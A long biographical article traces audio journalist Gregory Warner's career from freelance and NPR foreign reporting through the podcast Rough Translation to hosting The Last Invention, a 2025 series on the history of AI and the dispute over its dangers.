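# Gregory Warner: from NPR foreign correspondent to host of The Last Invention

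## Reporting from abroad, from freelance work to NPR's East Africa post

Gregory Warner is an American audio journalist who has freelanced in conflict zones, reported on health economics, and served as East Africa correspondent for NPR, the US public radio network. He has also hosted the podcasts Rough Translation, which NPR released from 2017 to 2023, and The Last Invention, an eight-part 2025 series on the history of artificial intelligence and the dispute over its dangers.

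Most of his work reached its audience through public radio, which in the United States consists of separate non-profit organisations, with no national station. NPR produces news programmes, mainly Morning Edition and All Things Considered. Independent local stations pay to carry them, alongside shows they make themselves or buy elsewhere. The stations rely on donations and sponsors, and Congress ended their federal funding in 2025. Stations also republish NPR's texts on their own websites, so a report Warner filed from Burundi may appear on the site of KPBS in San Diego or WFDD in North Carolina.

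NPR has competitors inside this system. American Public Media produces Marketplace, a daily business programme that many NPR stations carry. Two other shows did much to shape narrative audio, which is journalism told as a story, with scenes, characters and a narrator. This American Life gathers several stories around a weekly theme. In 2011, WBEZ in Chicago produced it and Public Radio International distributed it, according to the opening credits of the episode *Poultry Slam 2011* (2011). Radiolab comes from WNYC in New York, and Andy Mills, Warner's later partner on The Last Invention, worked there. Fresh Air, NPR's interview programme, described Radiolab as having begun with science and moved towards conflicting versions of the truth. This American Life and Radiolab both took stories from freelancers, which gave reporters without an employer a way onto the air.

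### Freelance work, 2007 to 2009

Before working in radio, Warner taught mystical philosophy in Ukraine, played piano in an East Hampton bar and investigated police brutality for New York City, according to *Behind the Mic*, an interview for the public television documentary series POV. He also spent a year visiting about 30 New York State prisons for a report to the legislature on mental health care. He then trained at the Salt Institute for Documentary Studies and, according to another version of the POV page, hosted a daily news show at North Country Public Radio. The earliest dated piece listed on WNYC's *Gregory Warner* page is a January 2007 story on stand-up comedy in New Orleans.

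A year later, Warner told a story from Afghanistan, "Afghan Elvis", on Radiolab's *Pop Music* (2008), an episode dated 21 March. The story begins with him playing "Those Were the Days", a song he knew from his mother, on his accordion. His translator asked how he had learned Afghan music. In Bidoun's *Those Were The Days*, a first-person account of the scene, the translator, Najib, is doing noisy sit-ups with a house guard and stops at the third song. Najib was sure that the tune belonged to a famous Afghan singer, Ahmad Zahir. He sang it, but it sounded nothing like the original, and Warner dropped the subject.

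In Radiolab's (2010) transcript, Warner recalls that people mentioned Zahir every time he played the song. Najib gave Warner his whole CD collection, on which Warner heard riffs from John Lennon, Nat King Cole and a good deal of Elvis. Zahir had become a star in the 1970s with such hybrids and died in unclear circumstances in 1979. In the rest of Radiolab's *Afghan Elvis*, Warner takes the accordion to meet Zahir's widow, a childhood friend and fans to learn why the songs have lasted. His playing prompted strangers to correct him, and their corrections led him to the story.

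His Pakistan story for This American Life, also from 2008, began as a report on smuggling at the Afghan border and became a story about a chicken, according to Frontline Club's *Gregory Warner talks chicken*. In This American Life's *You Gotta Ask Yourself One Question*, a former smuggler plans to break a friend out of prison and has bought him an expensive protective amulet. To test it first, he, Warner and Warner's translator go into the hills, put the amulet on a chicken and start shooting. The NPR biography at Side Effects Public Media's *Gregory Warner* describes him climbing mountains with smugglers, which makes a thirteen-minute comic story sound more like war reporting than it was.

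*Miner* (Warner, 2008), a much grimmer story, profiled Fidele Musafiri, who used a hammer and a spike to dig for coltan, a mineral needed for phones and laptops, in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo. Marketplace broadcast it on 20 November 2008 as part of WORKING, a series of profiles by the independent company Homelands Productions. Congo held about 80 percent of the world's coltan reserves, and military factions fought over the mines and made millions from them while the miners earned barely enough to live on. Warner went down illegal shafts to record the story. In *Fidele Musafiri, Miner* (2008), Homelands Productions called it "an extremely hard story to do, physically and emotionally". The piece, which lasts under eight minutes, won the 2009 award for best news feature from Third Coast (2009), a Chicago audio festival.

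Warner did all this as a freelancer, not as NPR's Afghanistan correspondent. Some of his documentaries aired on NPR programmes, but Side Effects Public Media's copy of the NPR biography places his conflict reporting before he joined the network. The podcaster Sam Harris, introducing the first episode of Warner and Mills's *The Last Invention* (2025), called Warner a former foreign correspondent in Russia as well as Afghanistan, but gave no date or employer. Neither the NPR biography nor Marketplace's *Gregory Warner* lists a Russian posting, though the Marketplace page mentions a reporting trip to Moscow, where he underwent a fear-based treatment for alcoholism for a story.

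### Health economics at Marketplace, 2009 to 2012

Warner joined Marketplace in November 2009 and became its senior reporter on the business of health care. The work was safer than the mines, but he thought it posed the same difficulty. "It's hard to make people care," he told an audience of health journalists in July 2012, in a talk that the Center for Health Journalism's *Gregory Warner Gets Creative with Health Care Stories* (2012) summarises. He doubted that the usual remedy, telling the story of a typical patient, explains much, because a problem such as obesity has so many causes that the link between one person and the trend gets lost. He looked instead for people who were profiting from a trend or contributing to it. He also learned from his former colleague Paddy Hirsch never to explain health care by reference to other health care. He tried odd forms too, including a video with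 hand puppets about patients who diagnose themselves online and a poem in the manner of Dr. Seuss on health-care jobs and the national debt.

Warner (2012) applied both rules in *The battle over billing codes*, on a subject that few listeners would have chosen. American doctors earn a fee for each procedure, and each procedure has a code. Warner explains the system through Larry Rabon, a urologist in South Carolina who decided to find every code he had failed to charge for. Rabon's wife, two daughters and son-in-law work in the practice, and for their holiday the family drives to Orlando for a billing conference across the street from Disney World.

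David Cutler, a Harvard health economist, explains the mechanism only after that. Insurers and Medicare, the federal programme for older people, pay less for each service, and doctors make up the loss by itemising more services. Hospitals once billed knee surgery and rehabilitation together, until they found that they could discharge the patient after the operation, send him to another floor for rehabilitation and charge twice. Costs therefore keep rising while the price of any single procedure stays down. Rabon, who compares it to chess, increased his revenue by 70 percent for the same amount of work. Warner then turns to the cost for everyone else. There are 2.2 billing workers for every doctor, and the Institute of Medicine estimates that the extra bureaucracy costs $360 billion a year.

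NPR's biography calls the feature a "musical journey", and its rhythm is noticeable even in the printed transcript. Warner breaks Cutler's sentences in half and finishes them himself, and Rabon's cry that there is a code for these things recurs throughout. One drawback of the fast cutting is that no insurer speaks, although Warner presents the subject as a war between two sides. Listeners can still explain afterwards why itemised billing reinforces itself. The piece won Third Coast's best news feature award for 2012, according to the festival's page for Warner's *The Battle Over Billing Codes* (2012).

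Those two Third Coast prizes went to known stories, but neither his Marketplace biography nor his NPR one names the work that won his better-known awards. The Marketplace biography lists two Edward R. Murrow awards, which honour broadcast journalism, so he must have earned them as a freelancer or at Marketplace. Only the later NPR biography lists a Peabody, one of the main prizes in American broadcasting. The Marketplace page also omits the 2012 Third Coast prize, so he probably won the Peabody after that page went up. The Peabody may be his share of a team's award.

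### East Africa for NPR

NPR hired Warner as East Africa correspondent at the same time as it hired Leila Fadel, the former Cairo bureau chief of The Washington Post. Adweek's *NPR Adds Two* is undated but gives July as Fadel's starting month and December as Warner's. The year was almost certainly 2012, since Warner was still reporting for Marketplace that April and was covering Kenya's election for NPR by March 2013.

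Warner covered breaking news in the post, along with other stories he found. WNYC's *Gregory Warner* lists stories from March 2015 on Zanzibar's spices and on a chef in Addis Ababa famous for insulting his customers. On 2 April, militants from the Somali group al-Shabab attacked a university in Garissa, in north-east Kenya, and killed nearly 150 people. Warner appeared in six NPR items on the group over the next six days. He also produced longer work, such as a 2016 story with the NPR programme Invisibilia about a Rwandan women's debate team.

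In a report broadcast in the spring of 2013, Warner described how Eritrean exiles used phone calls to organise resistance to the dictatorship. According to KERA's *With Robocalls, Eritrean Exiles Organize Passive Resistance* (2013), criticising the government is illegal in Eritrea, and even a complaint about a power cut can count as criticism. People who gather in groups of more than seven may end up at a police station. Isayas Sium, a software engineer in California, realised that people in Eritrea could not answer a call to march. He and other exiles instead asked them to stay at home on Friday nights, when Eritreans usually fill the cafés and cinemas, a protest that is hard to punish. The activists smuggled out a telephone directory and began ringing strangers, then switched to recorded calls, as telemarketers do.

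WFDD's *With Robocalls, Eritrean Exiles Organize Passive Resistance* transcribes the radio version, which includes a short clip of the recorded message. Unlike the web text, it compares the exiles to people at the bedside of a paralysed relative, waiting for a squeeze of the hand. It is uncertain how strongly people in Eritrea responded. The claim that staying in had become "kind of cool" comes from Selam Kidane, one of the organisers, who cites inside sources and recent refugees. No one speaks from within Eritrea. Warner includes an analyst from the International Crisis Group who thinks the experiment naive, and he closes with the count of 95,000 calls out and a handful back.

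In South Sudan, Warner reported on the missing information itself. KVPR's *When Do Food Shortages Become A Famine?* (2014) begins with Chris Hillbruner, whose job at a US government early-warning network was to determine how close a country had come to famine. In six years he had declared one, in Somalia in 2011. Famine is the technical term for the fifth and last phase on a scale of food insecurity. Thirty percent of children must be acutely malnourished, and one household in five must have an extreme lack of food. The scale also requires two deaths a day for every 10,000 people, which Warner leaves out. The north-east of South Sudan had reached phase four, "emergency", in which a fifth of households cannot meet basic survival needs even after selling all their animals and possessions.

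Experts had set the bar high on purpose, because aid agencies had raised too many false alarms about famine in the 1980s and 1990s. Warner then shows the harm a high bar can do. At least half of the 260,000 people killed by the Somali famine had died by the time it was declared, and money and cameras arrived afterwards. Holly Solberg of the charity CARE points out that preventing a famine is far cheaper than relieving one, yet the United Nations had raised only half of the $1.8 billion it needed for South Sudan that year. The best part of the piece is its last step, which shows that the war and floods causing the hunger were also keeping Hillbruner's teams out of the worst places, so he believed some pockets were worse off than he could classify. Only two people speak, both of them foreign professionals, and the hungry appear in a photograph, which suits a story about measurement but keeps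 the famine at a distance.

Warner spent much of the next two years covering Burundi. President Pierre Nkurunziza announced in April 2015 that he would run for a third term despite a two-term limit, and protests and killings followed. In July, WFDD carried Warner's report on the Imbonerakure, the ruling party's youth wing. Witnesses said its members had dressed as police and shot protesters. Its president, Denis Karera, described it to Warner as a volunteer league that builds schools and plants trees. A member of the group then came to Warner's hotel room and asked him to withhold his name and voice, so radio listeners hear only the interpreter. The man was nervous, and Warner had to calm him again after a housekeeper walked in. He went on to describe a warehouse where men choose a police or army uniform and collect weapons.

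Warner kept the interruption in, and it conveys the man's fear better than a description would. The account of the warehouse comes only from this one frightened witness, although the UN human rights chief had reported consistent testimony that the state was supplying the group with arms and sometimes uniforms. In the radio transcript, the interpreter says "We used to kill the protesters", while the web text attributes the killing to the group. This small difference is awkward because the man had just told Warner that he made excuses to avoid killing.

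Warner also reported on the link between the crisis and Burundi's peacekeeping abroad. In an on-air conversation that December, Warner (2015) called peacekeepers one of Burundi's prime exports, along with coffee and tea. In KPBS's *Burundian Peacekeeping Abroad Can Fuel Conflict At Home* (2016), Yolande Bouka, a researcher at the Institute for Security Studies, told him that a UN posting pays at least ten times a soldier's salary at home, with a generous sum for the family if he dies. To get a posting, a soldier must pledge loyalty to the government. Some soldiers, Bouka said, therefore believed that violence against the opposition would earn them one. This motive is Bouka's interpretation, but Warner had a second source for it. After the UN sent three Burundians home for abuses, a serving peacekeeper wrote to him that men who killed in the hope of a mission would now slow down.

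Warner met another of his subjects, Michael Sharp, by chance in late 2014, judging by the broadcast date. Warner was following the US envoy Russ Feingold across Lake Kivu, between Congo and Rwanda, on a boat the State Department had chartered. Sharp, a Kansan who worked for a Congolese church council, had talked his way aboard to ask Feingold for money. Every few weeks, he and his colleagues walked unarmed to the bases of the FDLR, a Rwandan rebel group in the Congolese forest. KPBS (2015) reported that they drank tea with the fighters under banana trees and avoided some topics, including child soldiers. By Sharp's count, about 1,600 rebels had surrendered.

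Warner wanted to know how tea could do that. Sharp told him the rebels were nostalgic for a Rwanda they imagined they had once ruled. Sharp treated this fantasy as homesickness rather than arguing with it, since homesick men can be persuaded to go home. His colleague Emmanuel Kambale was blunter with the older fighters, telling them that their children were growing up illiterate in the bush and would return to Rwanda as slaves. He chose the word "slaves" to frighten men who dreamed of ethnic domination.

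Norway had stopped paying for the programme, which cost $12,000 a month, and no new money came. Sharp went to work for a UN group of experts. In March 2017 he walked into rebel territory in Kasai-Central province with a Swedish colleague, Zaida Catalán, their interpreter and motorbike drivers. Two weeks later, his body and Catalán's were found in a shallow grave. Warner's essay about him, KPBS's *Remembering Michael Sharp* (2017), returns to the boat, where Sharp has at last found the nerve to approach Feingold. He is smiling and talking with his hands, but Warner cannot hear him over the motor.

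## Creating and hosting Rough Translation, 2017 to 2023

In the summer of 2016, while he was still NPR's East Africa correspondent, Warner reported on Rwanda's first all-female debate team for Invisibilia, an NPR podcast about human behaviour. The 1994 genocide had left Rwanda's population 60 to 70 percent female, according to WGBH's *Rwanda Ranks in the Top 5 for Gender Equity* (2018). Before the genocide, hardly any women owned land or worked outside the home. The country later wrote equality into law, but people still expected women to be humble and speak softly. The team's first debate was a disaster. WNYC's *Invisibilia* (2016) describes the episode as a test of the "power pose", the popular idea that people who act confident will become confident.

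Trying out an American idea on people in another country is close to what Warner did a year later in his own podcast, Rough Translation. It is uncertain whether one led to the other. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute that interviewed Warner that August, traced the podcast to NPR's Storytelling Lab, where staff tested ideas for audio projects, and did not mention the debate team.

NPR launched the show on 14 August 2017. Warner explained the premise in an essay, Michigan Public's *Bridging The Familiar And Unfamiliar Around The World, In 'Rough Translation'* (2017). Each episode would visit a different country for a story that reflected on something Americans were discussing at home. The first went to Brazil, where a national rule reserving jobs for black people had led to commissions that look at applicants' skin and hair to decide whether they qualify. Warner expected American listeners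 to find this shocking, and wrote that Brazilians did too, but for an entirely different reason.

He also wanted to put the reporter's foreignness into the story. People tell a foreigner a different version of events from the one they tell their neighbours. They may share a secret the neighbours would condemn, or say only what they think he came to hear. Warner called this the hardest part of a story to tell, and most news reports leave it out.

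Warner also worried that the word "international" would put listeners off. He told Poynter that it can suggest broccoli, and the familiar American subject was there to make the show more appealing. NPR's 17 existing foreign bureaus gave it an advantage over its rivals. Shows such as This American Life and Radiolab hesitated to send anyone abroad before they knew what the story would be, and Warner said such trips were expensive mainly because of the time they took, more than the air fares. He also said that if the podcast sounded as though it came from New York, it had failed.

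### How an episode works: the dating coach

"The Refugee's Dating Coach", from September 2017, runs for 38 minutes. NPR also published a shorter radio version and an article, which together show how Warner built the story.

Aktham Abulhusn came to Germany in early 2015 to study engineering. In Syria he had filmed uprisings with cameras hidden in pens and watches, and he had avoided love affairs because the authorities arrested wives to make their husbands surrender. He is Druze, a small religious minority, so few of the Syrian women he met in Berlin were likely to marry him. According to KPBS's *Navigating A New Culture, A Syrian Refugee In Germany Seeks A Dating* (2017), he spoke good German by then, tended bar at his university and would happily have dated a German. One medical student had asked for his number and taken him to watch football with her friends, but she stopped answering after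 a few more messages. He wondered whether he had done something culturally inappropriate, or whether she saw him as the kind of predatory refugee described in news reports.

Sophia Lierenfeld, a 28-year-old acting teacher and relationship coach, explains the German side. She runs a weekly improvised-theatre class, which Abulhusn attends to gain confidence. Half the participants are refugees. In a café, she asks for his phone and reads the messages, one of them aloud, while he blushes. The student had suggested cooking together, which to Lierenfeld obviously meant an evening at the student's home and an interest in sex. She guesses that Abulhusn's only mistake was not making a move.

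Abulhusn answers that he would have been scared to, because the student might only have been being kind to a refugee. Lierenfeld warns him that she is about to be a little mean, then calls this arrogant, because he is deciding for a grown woman what she wants when she can say no herself. He says he had never thought of it that way.

In the radio version, Warner takes no part in the café conversation but narrates between the lines of dialogue. In *Rough Translation* (Warner, 2017), Lierenfeld recalls that she dressed modestly for the first class because of what she had heard about men from Arabic-speaking countries. A week later she went back to wearing what she liked, and it made no difference. Warner's main contribution is to connect her caution with Abulhusn's shyness, which neither speaker does. He calls the shyness "the mirror" of her caution, since both had reacted to the same news.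 He also controls the pace. He describes Abulhusn studying Lierenfeld's face as she reads, and announces that she is about to tell Abulhusn something he never understood, so listeners wait with him for her verdict. The article omits Lierenfeld's clothes and gives more of Abulhusn's past, which makes it more of a profile.

After the verdict, Warner describes workshops across Europe that were teaching refugees that no means no and that a miniskirt is not an invitation. Abulhusn already knew that, but he was too protective. He learns that too much restraint can also be disrespectful, whereas an American who had followed the arguments about refugees and sexual harassment would probably have expected a lesson in restraint. The evidence about the student is weak, because she never speaks and Lierenfeld, who never met her, infers her wishes from a few texts. The episode also presents one Berlin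 coach's rules as German rules.

### Pills in Ukraine, couples in Delhi

Warner made the two episodes on abortion pills in Ukraine, released in January and February 2023, with Molly Webster of Radiolab and the European reporter Katz Laszlo. They are a different kind of story, in which the misunderstanding turns out to be the reporters' own.

The first half of Radiolab's *Ukraine* (2023) follows an effort to smuggle abortion pills into Ukraine. In April 2022, after reports that Russian soldiers had raped women in the occupied town of Bucha, a doctor in Germany named Vicki read that volunteers urgently needed the pills. She and her boyfriend, Ari, found a supplier who offered 500 kits, then 10,000, then 15,000. He was flying into Poland, where giving anyone an abortion pill is illegal, so he relabelled the pills as vitamin C. He marked the boxes with a whiteboard pen, which rubbed off on the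 way. The pills then went missing and turned up in a driver's private car. Warner calls this part "super suspicious" and says nobody had time to look into it. Two Ukrainian women, Yevgenia and Maria, eventually drove three boxes of loose pills over the border. The guard there was mostly interested in their broken tail light.

In October Warner and Laszlo went to Ukraine to find out who had used the pills. The second half of Radiolab's *Ukraine* begins to undermine the first. Dr. Olga, who had patients in Bucha, said that none had told her of a rape, though she had chosen not to ask. Her patients wanted abortions because they had lost homes or relatives, or had husbands in the army. Other doctors kept bringing up miscarriages. The same pills clear the womb after an incomplete miscarriage, and one of them, misoprostol, also stops bleeding and helps induce labour. A doctor in Lviv thought pregnancy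 complications had risen by about a third, though she found it hard to estimate. Laszlo kept asking about abortions until she realised that the doctors needed the pills at every stage of pregnancy.

Warner has a different role here, travelling, counting boxes in a flat where a hundred of them stand beside the beds, and asking the beginner's questions while Webster explains the medicine. The Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion only seven months before, but neither episode mentions American abortion law, leaving listeners to make the comparison themselves. Laszlo admits that no woman who had taken the pills for an abortion would talk, which leaves a large gap in the reporting. Doctors and friends speak for these women instead. The team is also careful with its most disturbing find, a hospital form that required abortion patients to agree to the sharing of their data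 in the interests of national security. Laszlo points out that this was one form in one hospital, and that they did not know where it came from.

The show's last season, Love Commandos, told a single story over five episodes. It was named after a group that sheltered Indian couples whose families opposed their marriages, often because the two came from different castes or religions. Lauren Frayer, NPR's India correspondent, visited the group's Delhi safehouse in 2018 and reported on it for Morning Edition. In early 2019 police arrested the founder, Sanjoy Sachdev. Couples accused him of extorting money from them and, according to India Currents' *NPR's Love Commandos*, of using them as cheap labour. He denied extortion and was still awaiting trial when the series came out.

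Frayer's essay for Michigan Public (2023) returns to that first visit. While she recorded, the couples gave short, courteous accounts of their romances and skipped the violence, "but their eyes were pleading". In 2017, Warner had described this problem of hosts shaping a story for the foreigner, and this time NPR had broadcast the result. In *Love Commandos*, Warner told Tamar Eisen that he was curious about how Sachdev told Western donors a story that fitted their own ideas of romantic love. He had not expected that the couples might have become pawns in it.

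The season also changed how the show handled translation. In most radio reports, an interpreter talks over the speaker. Tameez (2023) explains that for this season the translator Syed Bismillah Geelani wrote out every interview in Hindi with English letters, then in English, so that producers who didn't know Hindi could find the exact words they wanted to use. Listeners hear the Hindi first, then a loose English version with some context from the producer Raksha Kumar. Warner co-hosted with Frayer and Mansi Choksi, who both knew the subject far better than he did. Choksi, an author, had followed the group since 2016.

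### From single stories to themed seasons

The seven episodes of the first season had only the show's premise in common. *Seasons*, Warner's own catalogue of the show, lists the 2019 episodes under the title "The Rebels" and the next group under "School of Scandal". The themes were loose enough that "The Rebels" included both a search for a journalist missing in Iraq and a story about American evangelicals who tried to involve their church in fighting climate change. The catalogue also lists a season on Ukraine and Russia whose episodes date from 2019 to 2022, so Warner must have grouped some of them afterwards.

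Home/Front, a much tighter series from 2021, had seven episodes on the divide between American civilians and soldiers. NPR's veterans correspondent, Quil Lawrence, joined Warner as co-host. WSHU (2021) reported that fewer than one American in 200 was on active duty. *An NPR Podcast Wants to Help Bridge the Civilian/Military Divide* (2021) added that the social circles of veterans and civilians hardly overlap. The subject suited Rough Translation's method well, with the army treated as a foreign country. In "Battle Rattle", which KRCB summarises, Alicia Argelia meets Matt Lammers, a veteran who lost both legs and an arm in Iraq. Strangers kept thanking him awkwardly or asking what had happened, but Argelia offered friendship without pity. Lawrence explains to listeners what each side thinks it is saying, roughly as Lierenfeld did for Abulhusn.

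The season on work, called @Work, ran weekly from 1 June to 13 July 2022. It returned to the original plan of one country per episode, but every episode dealt with the same American worry about the place of work in a person's life. In China, a scooter thief who said he was tired of working became a hero to office workers. France had suspended a law against eating lunch at one's desk, and a historian wanted it restored. Portugal banned bosses from contacting employees after hours, which excited the foreign press far more than it did Portuguese workers. The last episode, listed in Podknife's *Rough Translation*, was set in the United States and featured two women who had become long-haul truckers.

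### Reception and the trouble with the premise

The podcast was second on the iTunes chart a week after its launch. USA Today recommended it that month as a way for listeners to get out of their bubbles, and The New York Times named it one of the ten best podcasts of 2021. Warner's NPR biography, on the archive site of Seattle station KUOW, also credits the show with several Overseas Press Club awards, and an earlier NPR note adds a Scripps Howard Award. Warner's catalogue calls the show "Peabody Award-winning", but the NPR biography lists that prize as his own, so the label is doubtful.

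Choosing foreign stories for what they reflect about America can turn people abroad into illustrations in somebody else's argument, and a subject with no American counterpart may never get an episode. Warner raised a related problem in a talk at the 2017 Third Coast conference. According to Digital Podcast's summary, he discussed editors' first question about any possible subject, whether the person is "a good talker". He asked what place American podcasts, with their relentless focus on "I", have for someone who speaks English as a third language or whose culture plays down the self.

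His answer was partly to make foreign attention itself the subject. "The Congo We Listen To", from the first season, follows a researcher to a village known worldwide for a mass rape, where something about the story seems wrong to her. In 2020 the show also covered the Dutch argument over Black Pete, a holiday character usually played in blackface. After police killed George Floyd in Minneapolis, the former Dutch MP Amma Asante told NPR, according to WNYC, that her country could no longer treat racism as an American matter.

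These episodes counter the criticism that foreigners serve only as a mirror, but they do less to address criticism of the show's choice of subjects. It is hard to see how Burundi's youth militia or the technical definition of famine, both of which Warner had covered from Nairobi, would have fit the show.

### Cancellation

In March 2023 NPR stopped production of Rough Translation, along with Invisibilia, the music podcast Louder Than a Riot and the year-old comedy spin-off Everyone & Their Mom. NPR reported on the decision itself, under a rule that bars executives from reviewing such stories before publication. According to that report, published by Michigan Public as *NPR cancels 4 podcasts amid major layoffs* (2023), the network faced a budget gap of more than $30 million. It laid off about 100 people and eliminated dozens of vacant positions, which would reduce its staff from about 1,200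 to 1,050. This was NPR's largest cut since the 2008 recession.

The main cause was a fall in advertising, as companies spent less in an uncertain economy, especially on podcasts. John Lansing, NPR's chief executive, called the situation "existential" and said that the network had to move too quickly for a full strategic overhaul. NPR cancelled no radio programmes and kept the podcasts that had grown into radio programmes, so local stations did not have to change their schedules. This left seasonal podcasts vulnerable to cuts, even those with good reviews. NPR planned to put its future investigative and narrative series under one title, Embedded. Anya Grundmann, who oversaw most of NPR's podcasts, conceded that it was losing "some excellent projects".

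Critics on social media pointed out that women and people of colour hosted most of the cancelled shows. Lansing replied that the layoffs left the make-up of the staff unchanged, at 42 percent people of colour and 58 percent women. His figures cover the whole workforce, so they do not show how the cancellations affected the mix of hosts.

In a Twitter message preserved by News Sniffer, Warner asked, "How to say goodbye to a show that you've made for 6 years?" and said he would be trying to figure it out. On 31 March he released a two-minute episode, *This Is Not A Goodbye* (Warner, 2023), to tell listeners that a summer season was still coming. Most of the staff who lost their jobs were to leave on 28 April, but he had 85 working days left. He named a newsletter after them, Around the World in 85 Days, and filled the podcast feed with old episodes until Love Commandos began on 26 July. In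 a later New Year's message, which NPR's *Rough Translation* lists under the name of its "former" host, he recommended three favourite episodes and suggested letting go of old goals instead of making resolutions.

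## From NPR to The Last Invention, 2023 to 2025

Warner probably left NPR in the summer of 2023, though no published source gives his last day. His 85 working days would have run out at the end of July or, allowing for public holidays, in early August. Love Commandos had only just begun by then, so either he stayed a little longer or he finished the season before it had all aired. The notes to his New Year message, dated 27 December, confirm that he had left.

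Warner kept the newsletter he had started that spring for Rough Translation's listeners. He had promised them favourite clips and behind-the-scenes stories once a week, and he also wanted them to meet each other, because he felt he was the only one who knew them all. While Love Commandos was running, he was already advertising the newsletter under a new name, Rough Transition. Reletter's *Rough Transition*, an entry in a newsletter directory, counts 41 issues by about June 2026. Weekly issues during those 85 working days would account for 17 of them, so if he kept his promise, he wrote only about two dozen more in the next three years.

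His other work from this period is harder to trace. The short biography Sam Harris published with the first episode of Warner and Mills's series credits Warner with stories for This American Life and The New York Times, but gives no titles or dates. The 2008 chicken story would count as one of them, though the biography uses the present tense, which suggests something newer. The credits are probably real, since false ones would be easy to detect. But the same biography includes the unconfirmed Russian posting and gives his East Africa title as bureau chief rather than correspondent. For 2024 and the first half of 2025, the newsletter is the only trace of his work, and the issues with known titles all came later.

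The table lists the work after Love Commandos that has a title and at least an approximate date. The newsletter dates are approximate because Reletter gives each issue's age in months.

| Date | Work | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2023 | New Year message on giving up old goals | Rough Translation feed |
| 2 October to 20 November 2025 | The Last Invention, eight episodes | Longview |
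| 27 October 2025 | "The 'Species-ist' Slur" | Longview's Substack |
| About November 2025 | "How AI Inherits The Earth" | Rough Transition |
| About November 2025 | "Expect Surprises", an invitation to a live call-in show | Rough Transition |
| About December 2025 | "Getting Your Nails Done During a Drone Strike" | Rough Transition |
| About January 2026 | "Crude Humor: What Venezuelan Oil Memes Are Telling Us" | Rough Transition |
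| 9 April 2026 | "Wetwear", a report on computers made with living brain cells | Reflector and The Last Invention feeds |
| April 2026 | "We Put Brain Cells in a Robot So It Could Do Your Laundry (Eventually)" | Rough Transition |

Two of the newsletter pieces have nothing to do with AI and could easily have been Rough Translation episodes. One starts with the nail salons that are thriving in wartime Ukraine. An artist in Kyiv who couldn't find work as an artist took a job in one. In the other, an academic friend in Caracas sends Warner jokes about oil after the American invasion of Venezuela. Warner admits he didn't really get them until he began talking to people there.

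### Andy Mills, Matthew Boll and Longview

Audio producers Andy Mills and Matthew Boll own Longview. Mills was a producer at Radiolab before moving to The New York Times, where he became director of new show development, according to his Longview biography. There he helped create The Daily, the paper's weekday news podcast, and made Rabbit Hole, about how internet algorithms affect people, and Caliphate, about the militant group Islamic State. In December 2020, the Times concluded that Caliphate had fallen short of the paper's standards because it relied heavily on a Canadian man's claim, which the paper could not verify, that he had killed for the group. Mills later created The Witch Trials of J.K. Rowling, about the novelist and the anger over her views on sex and gender.

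Boll was on the original team at Gimlet, a podcast company, and helped manage the transition after Spotify bought it. He helped create the crime series Crimetown and the fiction podcast The Horror of Dolores Roach, and won a Peabody for his work on the music of the podcast Uncivil. He produced The Witch Trials with Mills, and the two then made Reflector, a documentary podcast that is now Longview's other show.

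On its Substack page, Longview promises to stay independent of parties and movements and argues that understanding why people disagree is often more useful than picking a side. Rough Translation had a similar aim, though it usually focused on disagreements between countries.

The two employers differed more in how they paid for their work. Rough Translation had depended on a large network whose podcast advertising had collapsed. Before the eighth episode of The Last Invention, Boll tells listeners that the project exists only because of subscribers, since advertising helps but isn't enough. The series carried advertisements from Ground News, which compares how different outlets cover the same event, and from FIRE, a free-speech organisation. In the same appeal, Boll lists Longview's other investigations, including ones on the economy, longevity and the far right. Longview had no network of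 stations to carry its work, so it reached people through other outlets. Harris released the first episode of The Last Invention on his own podcast, and the newsletter Tangle turned the reporting into an article for its readers.

### From a tip to a series

The series began with a tip, which its first episode recounts. In the spring of 2025, Mike Brock, a former technology executive, told Mills about what he believed was a plot to replace the American government with AI. Mills could not confirm parts of the story, but while making calls to check it, he found a much larger dispute over whether anyone should try to build an AI more capable than people, and how fast. That dispute became the subject of the series.

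Tangle's *Is this the last invention?* dates the start of the investigation to March, so Brock must have reached Mills either early in the spring or when Mills was already looking into AI. Mills and Boll posted an announcement on their Substack on 17 March, and Longview's archive then shows no posts for six months.

A few months before the release, Mills and Boll approached Isaac Saul, the founder of Tangle, and gave his staff notes, rough cuts and access to their internal discussions. Saul's article was a joint project with Longview, so his praise for the podcast is weak evidence of its quality, but his account of who did what is more useful. He describes Mills and Boll as leading the investigation and Warner as one of a team of journalists working with them. He also credits Mills with inventing the name "scouts", after the Boy Scouts' motto about being prepared. The series uses the name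 for people who think superintelligence is probably coming and want the world to get ready.

Warner was working on the series by that summer, when he and Mills went to Geneva for AI for Good, a United Nations conference on using AI against problems such as poverty and climate change. Longview's *The Accelerationists* (2025), the eighth episode, opens with their recordings from the conference, in which Mills says the place is packed and shows Warner around the hall. Over three days they met aid workers, academics, government delegations and staff from companies such as Microsoft, Huawei and Google.

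Both men took part in the exhibitors' demonstrations. Olivier Oullier, a French neuroscientist, placed a headset on Mills, asked to monitor his brainwaves, and told him the headset would let him move a computer mouse by thinking. Guido de Croon, a Dutch roboticist, switched on an insect-sized drone, which he hopes will one day inspect individual tomato plants for thirst and disease. It flapped around the room and landed on Warner's open palm. "Dude, this really feels alive," Warner said, and he later warned it not to fly into the flame.

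Warner had reported this way since he took his accordion to Afghanistan. The scene gives the optimists' case some charm before anyone argues for it. It also shows that he did more than read a script, although Mills did most of the episode's interviews.

Mills and Boll announced Longview and The Last Invention on 18 September in a post headed "We're Back". Warner's name is not on it. The first episode came out on 2 October, and Longview published a release post the next day that listed Warner among its authors. New episodes followed every Thursday until 20 November.

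### Why Warner

Neither Warner nor Mills has publicly explained why Longview asked Warner to host or why he agreed. There is no record of the two working together before 2025. Both had worked with Radiolab, but Warner only as an outside contributor, so they may not have met there.

One reason may be that Mills had usually made shows with somebody else as the main voice: Michael Barbaro on The Daily, the technology columnist Kevin Roose on Rabbit Hole, and Megan Phelps-Roper on The Witch Trials. Phelps-Roper was also on the team for The Last Invention, so Longview chose Warner even though it already had an experienced host. Warner had spent six years explaining to American listeners what unfamiliar groups of people meant by what they said, and a series on the factions in AI would need something similar. Judging by his earlier work, he was also new to the subject, so he could ask the questions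 a listener would. These reasons are inferences, and he may simply have been available.

His formal position at Longview is just as unclear. The company's team page lists only Mills and Boll, so he was evidently not a founder, but the page doesn't show whether he was an employee or a contractor on the series.

### Host or co-host

Warner hosted the original series. Longview's credits name him as the sole host of each of the eight episodes and list him second, after Mills, among the reporters and producers. Tangle also calls him the host.

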